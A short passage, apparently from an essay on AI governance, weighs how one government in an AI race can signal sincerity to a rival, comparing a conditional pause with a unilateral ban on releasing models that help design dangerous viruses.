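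A can't get ten months back. It could offer to pause only if B pauses too, but that is a weaker signal, because an insincere government could make the same offer expecting B to refuse. A more sensible first step would be to forbid its own companies to release models that help people design dangerous viruses, and to leave a wider slowdown for negotiation. A would lose little of its lead by doing this, so the ban would be weaker evidence of its motives, but it would reduce the danger even if B did nothing.
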